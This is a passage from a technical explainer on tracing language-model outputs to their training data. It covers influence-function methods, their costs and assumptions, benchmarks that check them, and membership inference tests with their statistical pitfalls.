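where $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the data used at step $t$. Each later step can shrink the change, let it pass or amplify it. In the example with the mean, the curvature is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 every later step keeps 90% of the change. After 20 steps, only 12% is left.

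This formula is for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which averages past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that this mismatch was a major source of error. In one GPT-2 experiment, their version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence, raised the rank correlation with the effects of actually removing examples from 0.48 to 0.84. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error increases with the learning rate and the number of steps that follow, so scores are least reliable for examples seen early in a long run.

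MAGIC (2025) treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works backwards through it, much as ordinary training works backwards through the layers of a model. This gives the exact rate at which the loss on the query changes with the weight of each training example. That rate describes small changes in weight, so it only approximates the effect of removing an example completely.

Working backwards requires the model's state at every step, and saving every state would take too much space. MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others. For $N$ steps, its original scheme stores a number of states proportional to $\log N$ and needs computation proportional to $N\log N$. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that stores about $\sqrt N$ states and needs computation proportional to $N$. A run of 10,000 steps would then require about 100 saved states. For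 a model with 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW at full precision, each state takes up about 84 gigabytes, so 100 states would take up about 8.4 terabytes.

SOURCE (2024) is a compromise that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints.

The table shows how long several methods took in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who scored 64 queries on one B200 GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory. The training set had only about 65,000 tokens. The times don't include training the model.

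| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 34 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 17 seconds | 7 minutes | 57 minutes |
| AdamW-influence on a sample of the weights | 28 seconds | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| SOURCE | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | not enough disk space |
| MAGIC | 21 minutes | not enough memory | not enough memory |

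These times depend heavily on the software. The EK-FAC row is for dattri-LLM, Liu and colleagues' library. On GPT-2, the same method took ten times as long in Bergson, Quirke and colleagues' library.

### What current libraries can do

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use the more accurate tracing methods had to program them. Bergson includes the first open implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, it ran gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model. dattri-LLM has since run both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 GPUs, using shortened gradients.

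Large training sets are still slow to score. On the largest model, dattri-LLM's EK-FAC processed 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take about eleven years on four GPUs, or four days on 4,000 if the work divided perfectly. One solution is to store shortened gradients on disk and reuse them for later queries. Another is to score only a shortlist. Bao and colleagues shortlist documents that are similar in meaning to the query, but this excludes influential documents on other subjects, such as those that Chang and colleagues found to reinforce a model's priors about common names.

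Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. But MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training, and many developers who release a model's weights publish only the final version. Outsiders can then apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. In the recall example, the student's developers could use MAGIC for the training stage that used the 1,000 pairs, even if someone else had pretrained the model.

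Such a trace takes less computation if the developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model and scored each of 130 million training tokens separately. Tracers should also check which weights a library covers. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only some parts of a layer, called experts. For recent versions of this design, Bergson doesn't track the experts or the router, so its scores would miss any influence through those weights.

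### The assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation relies on three assumptions. In step 2, the gradient at the final weights has to be zero, but developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In step 3, $H$ has to be invertible, and for $\hat\theta$ to be a unique minimum, $H$ must be positive definite, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction. A neural network's loss is flat in many directions, so the inverse doesn't exist, and it curves downwards in some others, where the predicted change has the wrong sign. Finally, a straight line has to be a good approximation for a change of this size.

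The last assumption is more plausible for one document among millions than for a publisher's whole archive. Tracers usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. In the example with the mean, the predictions for removing 3 and 10 add up to −1.25, but removing both moves the mean by −2.5. Repetition causes a similar problem, as it does with interchangeable documents in a prompt. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs contain the figure 12,000, their scores can add up to far less than the effect of removing them all.

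According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the original formula performs poorly in practice. The usual fix replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists. Damping also shrinks the estimates. With $\lambda = 1$, the predicted change in the mean would be −0.75 instead of −1.5. If $\lambda$ is very large, it outweighs $G$ and the ranking matches the one from gradient similarity.

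Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the repaired formula still disagrees with retraining. They divided the gap into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random weights and can end at a different solution, but the formula describes a move away from the existing weights.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to those weights.
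- If the original training stopped early, retraining to a minimum also changes the model simply by training it for longer.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The software computes the inverse only approximately.

For most networks, the errors from the straight line and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller than the combined effect of starting point, damping and unfinished training. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. If $\theta^s$ are the weights at which training stopped, it estimates the solution of

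$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac1n L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which for a language model measures how far the predicted probabilities for training example $i$ have moved from those of the finished model. The solution, as a function of the weight on $z$, is called the proximal Bregman response function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula is this function's exact influence, so it has no error for a sufficiently small change in that weight.

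In the recall example, the question is now closer to how the answer about the recall would change if we made the finished student worse at this pair while keeping its other predictions and its weights as nearly unchanged as possible. The original question was what the student would have answered if it had never seen the pair.

Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. They consider it more useful than retraining when the original training stopped early, because retraining would also include the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with $z$. Their argument is convincing for a developer who wants to know which examples to inspect. But a high influence score does not establish an author's claim that a model could not have produced an answer without a particular book, because that claim is about a model that never learned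 from the book.

### From pretraining through fine-tuning

If the student learned about the recall in pretraining, the trace has to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. A simple approach is to apply the ordinary formula to the fine-tuned model, with pretraining documents as the training examples. This works only if the model still produces the same kind of output. If developers replace its last layer so that it sorts texts into two categories, it no longer predicts tokens, so it has no pretraining loss to differentiate.

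Estimating a pretraining document's influence on a fine-tuned model also raises a problem of principle, identified in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020). When fine-tuning updates all the weights, the pretrained weights are only a starting point. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and pretraining documents would have no influence. In practice, fine-tuning usually settles near where it began, so the paper treats it as minimising the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

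Bao and colleagues extend this to language models with billions of parameters. With a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$, their score for a pretraining document $z$ is

$$\nabla L(q,\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top \big(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I\big)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{\text{pt}}),$$

where "pt" stands for pretraining and "ft" for fine-tuning. Reading from right to left, the document pulls on the pretrained weights, the inverse curvature of pretraining turns this into a movement, and the inverse curvature of fine-tuning determines how much of the movement survives. In directions where the fine-tuning data have little effect on the loss, the change carries over. Where they have a strong effect, fine-tuning overrides it. The software replaces both Hessians with damped EK-FAC approximations.

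The full derivation has an additional factor of $\alpha$, which doesn't affect the ranking but does affect the predicted size of the change. Suppose we "pretrain" on 1, 2, 3 and 10, then "fine-tune" on numbers with a mean of 6, with $\alpha = 0.25$. The result is 5.6. If we remove 10 from the first stage, the result is 5.2, a change of −0.4, which is a fifth of the −2 change before fine-tuning. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the change would be almost zero. Real fine-tuning doesn't include the penalty that $\alpha$ scales, so $\alpha$ has no correct value. These scores can therefore be used to rank pretraining documents, but not to measure how much an answer would change if one were removed.

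To test whether fine-tuned weights stay close to their original values, Bao and colleagues compared two pairs of models, with about 560 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size. This makes the assumption plausible for these models, but a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot, and longer fine-tuning may move the weights further.

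They then tested whether the two-stage formula finds the sources of facts better than the ordinary formula. They asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model, questions such as where a person was born, and scored a collection of sentences, some of which stated the answer. The two-stage formula ranked the right sentences higher than the ordinary formula, keyword search and gradient similarity did, but only when the damping was very small ($10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$), and even its best result was far from perfect. At $10^{-4}$, the two formulas and gradient similarity performed about equally well.

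The test also provides limited evidence about influence because it measured support, counting a sentence as correct if it stated the fact. Bao and colleagues confirmed that about 97% of the answers, such as place names, occurred somewhere in the pretraining data, but this doesn't show that the model learned each fact from the sentence in the collection.

In another example, dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters, generated the answer that fortune cookies originated in China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest score, they are not a tradition in China, and a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article is on the right subject, but the shortlist had already been selected for similarity to the question. The article also contradicts the answer, so a reader who took it as a citation would be misled.

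SOURCE is a natural alternative for models trained in several stages, because it can treat each stage as one or more segments of the same run. Bao and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because no implementation was available, but Bergson has since provided one.

### What reinforcement learning would add

Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. In principle, this stage adds a third inverse curvature to the product and another assumption that the weights stay close. But it also makes answers with poor rewards less likely, and the curvature for those answers has the opposite sign, so even the Gauss–Newton matrix can have negative curvature. The formulas above also treat the training text as fixed, but in this stage the model writes that text, so removing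 a pretraining document could change it.

Current libraries provide some of the parts. dattri-LLM can record gradients during reinforcement learning without changes to the training code. Bergson can trace a behaviour that has no single correct text, such as giving harmful advice. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a second model scores how strongly each one shows the behaviour. Bergson turns these scores into a query gradient that points towards more of the behaviour, and compares it with the gradients of ordinary training examples. This method uses the loss function of reinforcement learning to define the query, but it does not trace influence through a reinforcement learning stage the model has already completed.

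## Checking influence estimates against known answers

Influence-function software gives every training example a score, whether or not the estimate is accurate. To judge the resulting ranking, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and they have three main ways to create them.

The most direct check is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. If the answer changes more than it does after removing the same number of random examples, the top-ranked examples influenced it as a group. This doesn't show which of them mattered.

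Researchers also invent facts, train a model on documents that state them, and test whether a method ranks those documents first. Because the facts exist nowhere else, the model must have learned them from those documents. This test measures how well a method finds a known source, but in conditions that may be far simpler than those of a real corpus.

Researchers can also remove every example that has some property, such as a grammatical construction, and train a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on all the data learns the construction, the removed examples were necessary for learning it, and a good influence ranking should place many of them near the top.

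### Random variation between training runs

Retraining is an imperfect check on influence estimates because two training runs on the same data produce different models if the data come in a different order. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this variation. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned from them. Then they retrained the model eight times with different random seeds, without removing any data. The retrained models learned between 80% and 92% of the 50 facts, and 86% on average.

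A researcher who compared a retrained model with the original, which knew all 50, would therefore blame the removal for a 14-point loss that happens even without it. The original tests of TRAK used that baseline. Yu and colleagues instead compare each retrained model with a control trained with the same seed on the full data.

Even with a control, small effects are hard to detect. The spread of 80% to 92% corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. If removing some documents really lowered the result by 2 points, researchers would need about 32 pairs of independent runs for the average difference to be twice its standard error. Removing one document out of a million usually has a much smaller effect, so researchers remove documents in groups.

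### Invented functions and sorting rules

To test methods without this noise, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a set of planted facts. In one task, the model learns functions that each return a single fixed value. A document might explain, in the style of a tutorial or cheat sheet, that the function f7 returns v7 for every input. Both names are new tokens that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. The test question, such as "The output of f7(52) is", uses wording that appears in none of these documents.

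The other task teaches sorting rules. For example, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The test question describes a "valise" with a combination of properties that the model has not seen.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on many versions of these datasets, changing one feature at a time. Each fact appears in one document in some versions and in up to 50 differently worded documents in others. Some versions of the function task also contain distractors, which are single lines such as "The output of g7(31) is v7" that have the same wording and answer as the question but are about another function.

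The table shows recall for 50 facts. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method places in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents | Functions, 50 documents and distractors | Sorting rules, 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, longer shortened gradients | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
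| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. It uses nothing from the model and still beats every influence method. But CATT suits it unusually well, because a name like f7 appears in the question and the right documents but almost nowhere else. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in which matching words is not a reliable shortcut.

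TRAK's recall collapses partly because the standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 50 documents per fact, recall is much higher when it keeps about 127,000. The effect of repeating a fact across documents is also less clear than the table suggests, because every fine-tuning run without distractors had about 1,000 steps. The model therefore saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. The drop could come from the larger number of documents or from the model seeing each one fewer times.

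The FakeWiki test in *DataDignity* has a similar aim but measures support rather than influence. A method could therefore do well on it without any information about what the model learned from each document.

### Why the right documents scored so low

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues scored each token of a training document separately. In a document about f7, only the few tokens that give the answer, v7, matter for the question. These tokens contributed little to the document's score because of the loss function.

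Suppose the model gives a token the probability $p$. The ordinary loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose slope is $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. The first slope is $(1-p)$ times the second, so the same is true of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

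By the end of fine-tuning, the model assigns a high probability $p$ to the answer tokens in its training documents. When $p$ is 0.99, a token's cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, so the token adds almost nothing to the score. Tokens that the model still predicts poorly dominate the score instead. In one document about a sorting rule, the names of items scored highest, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words "Cedar" and "Birch" scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

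The researchers combined this change with another, averaging only the ten highest token scores in a document instead of all of them. For gradient similarity on functions with 50 documents per fact and distractors, recall rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the new loss alone, to 0.30 with the top ten alone, and to 1.00 with both. Averaged over all tasks, the combination improved six methods by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (gradient similarity) percentage points. The sorting rules remained hard, and the best method, EK-FAC, averaged only 0.55 on them.

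The researchers describe the problem as dilution, meaning that a few informative tokens get lost among hundreds of others, but with distractors much of it has a simpler cause. Averaging favours short documents, and a distractor has about 12 tokens while a real document has about 240. When the researchers summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, EK-FAC's recall on functions with distractors rose from 0.18 to 0.99 without selecting tokens. A tracer therefore needs to know whether a library reports sums or averages before comparing documents of different lengths.

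The improved score is also further from the formula in the previous section. The model was trained with cross-entropy, so removing a document removes its cross-entropy gradient, and a score based on log-odds no longer estimates the effect of that removal. The score may work because the model was still unsure of the answer tokens when it first learned from them, which the final weights no longer reflect. It is also hard to choose how many tokens to keep when tracing a real answer, because there are no known sources to check the choice against.

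### Corpora with and without a property

CATT adds facts to an already pretrained model. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates on pretraining itself by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical constructions, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing that construction. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and some that mention only one.

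They then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item they ranked about 5 million training sentences by influence contrast, which is a sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on an incorrect one. For "The boy hurt himself", the incorrect version is "The boy hurt herself".

The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction, on average, for the largest model. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the step that corrects the variation along each direction.

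| Construction | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 12% | 20% | 30% |

For facts, at most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact when the models were trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and at most 26% did when the model was trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best there, with K-FAC close behind.

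BM25 found sentences with "himself" and similar words every time. It matched the best influence method on questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse on everything else. It did poorly on facts partly because the test contrasted a correct sentence with an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the other words cancel out and BM25 ends up searching for "France". It improved a lot when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

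The influence methods sometimes had the opposite problem. For "himself" and for words like "anymore", they found far fewer relevant sentences without the contrast. A tracer can also use a contrast when a plausible wrong answer is available. In the recall example, the tracer would subtract each pair's influence on "21,000" from its influence on "12,000", so that pairs that merely teach the student to answer with a number score lower.

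Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the test item. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself" over "herself". With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a very short text more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. However, they found these categories by inspecting the results and did not retrain without the related sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that these plausibly relevant sentences influenced the model.

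Random variation affects this check too, because the researchers trained each model only once and shuffled the data separately for each. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model knew 261 that the filtered model did not, but the filtered model knew 158 that the full model did not. Removing sentences may have caused some of these reversals. For example, if removing a fact about Warsaw makes the model less likely to name Warsaw, it may get the capital of the Czech Republic right for the first time. But chance probably explains many of the reversals. If so, it also explains some of the 261, and for those facts the removed sentences would be the wrong answer to check influence estimates against.

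### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour need to know whether acting on the top-ranked examples has the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained each model, keeping the data in the same order, after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers.

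Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and doubling examples, but these changes had small, inconsistent effects that sometimes went the wrong way. The effect did not increase steadily with other weights either. Rewriting the examples was much more effective. Replacing the answers with polite refusals to guess made the models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

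The pattern was similar for examples ranked by their influence on refusing dangerous requests. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test. Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to strengthen refusal lowered the score to 0.816, while doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken it raised the score to 0.863. Rewriting the first group to comply with requests reduced the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples reduced it to 0.631.

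Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that influence functions identify good places to intervene, even if the predicted effects of reweighting fail to appear. That is useful to a developer, but much less so to someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from, because a rewritten example teaches the model something that was never in the original data. For that purpose, the deletion result is the relevant one, because the question is what the model would have done without these examples.

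### Whether different methods agree

Someone tracing an output might trust the result more if several methods chose the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

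One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used embeddings and the other used shared words. Correlations between complete rankings were low across families, and close to zero between gradient-based and embedding-based methods.

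Even the higher figures need care, because the researchers fitted the prediction separately for each query and allowed it to reverse the order. A method that ranked documents exactly backwards would therefore count as perfectly predictable. This may partly explain why gradient similarity predicted influence-function scores well even though their rankings hardly correlated.

Agreement between gradient similarity and EK-FAC is weak confirmation because both start from the same gradients and can share errors. Disagreement between EK-FAC and a keyword search is normal and doesn't show which is wrong. The results are further evidence against shortlisting documents by similarity in meaning before computing influence. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. Anyone judging a trace should ask which methods the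 tracer ran and whether the tracer chose them before seeing the results.

### Poor estimates or the wrong test

Influence methods often fail to find the documents that state a fact. Either the estimates are poor, or those documents are not what influenced the model. The retraining experiment by Yu and colleagues is the best evidence on this, because it compares documents that state a fact with documents that influence methods select. They removed 11,522 of the 1.56 million examples, the number annotated as stating one of the 50 facts, and chose which ones to remove in several different ways.

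| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples among those removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fact-stating examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK's choice | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK's choice, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC's choice | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC's choice, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |

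(The percentages give the share of all fact-stating examples that each choice included.)

Removing every annotated statement of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing EK-FAC's improved choice of examples lowered it by 46, even though most of those statements stayed in place. EK-FAC's choice was therefore much better by the definition of influence, but a test that only counted documents stating the facts would have ranked it far below BM25. Some of the 46-point drop reflects broader damage, since accuracy also fell by 14 points on other facts of the same types. This happened because some of the removed examples had taught the model what kind of answer a question needs. Most of the drop was still specific to the 50 facts. It is unclear how the model kept so many facts after every annotated statement of them was removed. The annotations may have missed some statements, or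 the model may have guessed well from related ones.

But the same table shows that the standard estimates are poor. Removing the examples chosen by TRAK's usual score caused a drop of 8 points. Removing the same number chosen by the log-odds version caused a drop of 40, so the usual score had missed more influential examples. This failure has nothing to do with whether a document states a fact.

CATT supports the same conclusion because its planted documents are the only possible source of the facts, but its recall figures don't measure influence exactly. When 50 interchangeable documents teach the same fact, an accurate estimate of each one's effect could be close to zero. A distractor that ends in v7 might also have real influence, by making v7 a more likely answer to a question with the same wording. These complications probably don't explain most of the original failures, because the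 improved scores reach near-perfect recall on functions.

Both readings are therefore partly right, and which matters more probably depends on what someone wants to explain. Deleting top-ranked examples worked for individual facts in Yu and colleagues' experiment but not for abstention in Luo and colleagues'. A habit such as abstaining may depend on so many examples that deleting 2.5% of them makes little difference, but no experiment has yet compared the two cases under the same conditions.

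In the recall example, a keyword search of the student's 1,000 pairs would quickly find the ones that contain 12,000. An influence ranking might add pairs about other recalls, which taught the student to answer such questions with a number of units. To test whether either group influenced the answer, the developers can fine-tune the student several times without that group, then do the same with random groups of equal size. This takes little compute with so few pairs. The developers should also check the student's answers about other recalls to see whether the deletion removed one figure or the ability to give figures at all.

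## Testing whether a text was in the training data

The best way to check an influence estimate is to delete examples and retrain the model, which requires the training data. A publisher or privacy auditor usually has only a suspected text and some access to the finished model, so they ask the narrower question of whether the text was in the training data. Membership inference is a statistical test for this.

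Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, imagine a developer who collects a dataset that includes the text, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the text before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed the text, and the alternative is that it stayed in. The tester computes a number from the model and the text, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number would be unusual for a model trained without the text. The false-positive rate is therefore the probability, over possible training runs, that the test flags a model trained on everything in the dataset except this text.

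A positive result doesn't show that the text influenced any particular answer. In the recall example, one of the 1,000 pairs might give the product's price. A test could correctly identify that pair as training data, even though the student would still answer 12,000 without it. A negative result is only weak evidence that a text was absent, because most tests miss most of the texts that were in the data.

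### From a loss threshold to reference models

The simplest test flags a text if the model's average loss on it is below a threshold, since training lowers the loss on training texts. This takes one pass through the model. But loss depends much more on how predictable a text is than on whether the model trained on it, so the test can flag a standard legal disclaimer that wasn't in the training data and miss an unusual poem that was. One correction divides the loss by the text's size when compressed with zlib, a common compression program, because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict.

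Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely K% of a text's tokens, on the theory that an unfamiliar text contains more tokens to which the model gives a low probability (Wu and Cao, 2025, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*). Suppose all five tokens of one text have a log-probability of −1, while another text has four tokens at 0 and one at −5. Both average −1, so a loss threshold can't separate them. With K set to 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely token in each text, so the scores are −1 and −5, and the first text looks more like training data. A variant, Min-K%++, also adjusts each token's score for how hard that position was for the model to predict.

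Stronger tests estimate what the loss on the same text would have been with and without training on it. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, works as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of texts that includes the text in question, $x$.
2. Train many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have trained on $x$.
3. Compute the loss on $x$ in every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models trained with $x$ and another to the losses from models trained without it.
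4. Compute the loss $\ell$ on $x$ in the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}.$$

If the curves are centred on 2.0 and 2.2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a loss of 2.0 gives a ratio of 7.4, a loss of 2.1 gives 1, and a loss of 2.2 gives 0.14. The test flags $x$ if the ratio is above a threshold. Because both curves are for the same text, a text no longer looks like training data just because it is easy to predict.

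Step 2 takes most of the compute. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 reference models because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The same reference models can be used to test every text in the pool, but for a target with a billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training 128 of them still takes about 2.6 trillion tokens.

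RMIA, from 2024, can work with one or two reference models. It calculates the ratio of the text's probability under the target model to its probability under the references, does the same for many other texts, and scores the text by how many of them have a lower ratio. Hayes and colleagues compared RMIA with LiRA and found LiRA more effective for pretrained language models. A tester with a single reference model trained without the text can subtract that model's log-probability for the text from the target's.

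All of these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's written output. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues give the model the beginning of a text, sample several continuations, and measure how much of the real continuation the samples reproduce word for word.

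### What a positive result is worth

As in the earlier example of a privacy audit, the value of a positive result depends on how many of the tested texts were members. Suppose 100 of a publisher's 1,000 articles were in the training data. A test with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 10 of them and 9 of the others, so a positive result means a 53% chance of membership. If $\pi$ is the share of members before testing (the prior), the general formula is

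$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. A negative result changes even less. Of the 981 articles that the test didn't flag, 90 were members, so the chance of membership falls only from 10% to 9.2%.

Tests of single documents can be weaker than this. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), a simple likelihood ratio detected 3.8% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, although the researchers could compare the target model with a nearly identical one trained without those texts. The table shows what a positive result would mean for each pair of detection and false-positive rates.

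| Share of members before testing | True-positive rate 10% | True-positive rate 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 30% |
| 50% | 91% | 79% |

The prior has to come from other evidence, such as server logs showing that the developer's crawler downloaded the page.

### Differences that give the answer away

To measure a false-positive rate, researchers need texts that were definitely not in the training data, such as texts written after the developers collected it. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. But *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words, without using any language model, found 94.7% of the supposed members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best membership test did far worse on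 the same articles.

The classifier succeeds because an article that mentions an event in February 2023 can't date from 2016. A membership test can benefit from the same difference less directly, because a model trained in 2022 predicts the names and events of 2016 better than those of 2023, even in articles it never trained on. Hallinan and colleagues' output-only test reached an AUC of up to 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA. But they acknowledge that the benchmark has this weakness, so they also built a harder version from old and new revisions of the same articles.

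Formatting can have the same effect. Banaei and colleagues added text from the LaTeX source files of some papers to the training data and compared it with text from the PDFs of other papers. Scores from a model trained on neither group separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When both groups were in the same format, the AUC was 0.47 or 0.48.

Even cleaning the data can introduce a difference between members and non-members. One benchmark removes non-members that overlap with the training data, to make sure they are unseen. The remaining non-members are more unusual than the members, and on some parts of the benchmark a word-counting classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.86. To judge a reported success, readers therefore need to know how well a classifier does on the same texts without using the model.

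### How well the tests work on comparable texts

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, CheckMIABench, relies on developers shuffling their data before training. Texts from before and after any point in the first pass through the data should then be alike. The researchers took Pythia models just over 95% of the way through this pass and counted the texts used so far as members of the training data and later ones as non-members. Classifiers without access to the models had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, as expected if the two groups are alike. Six membership tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored in the same range. None was significantly better than chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out an AUC of about 0.52.

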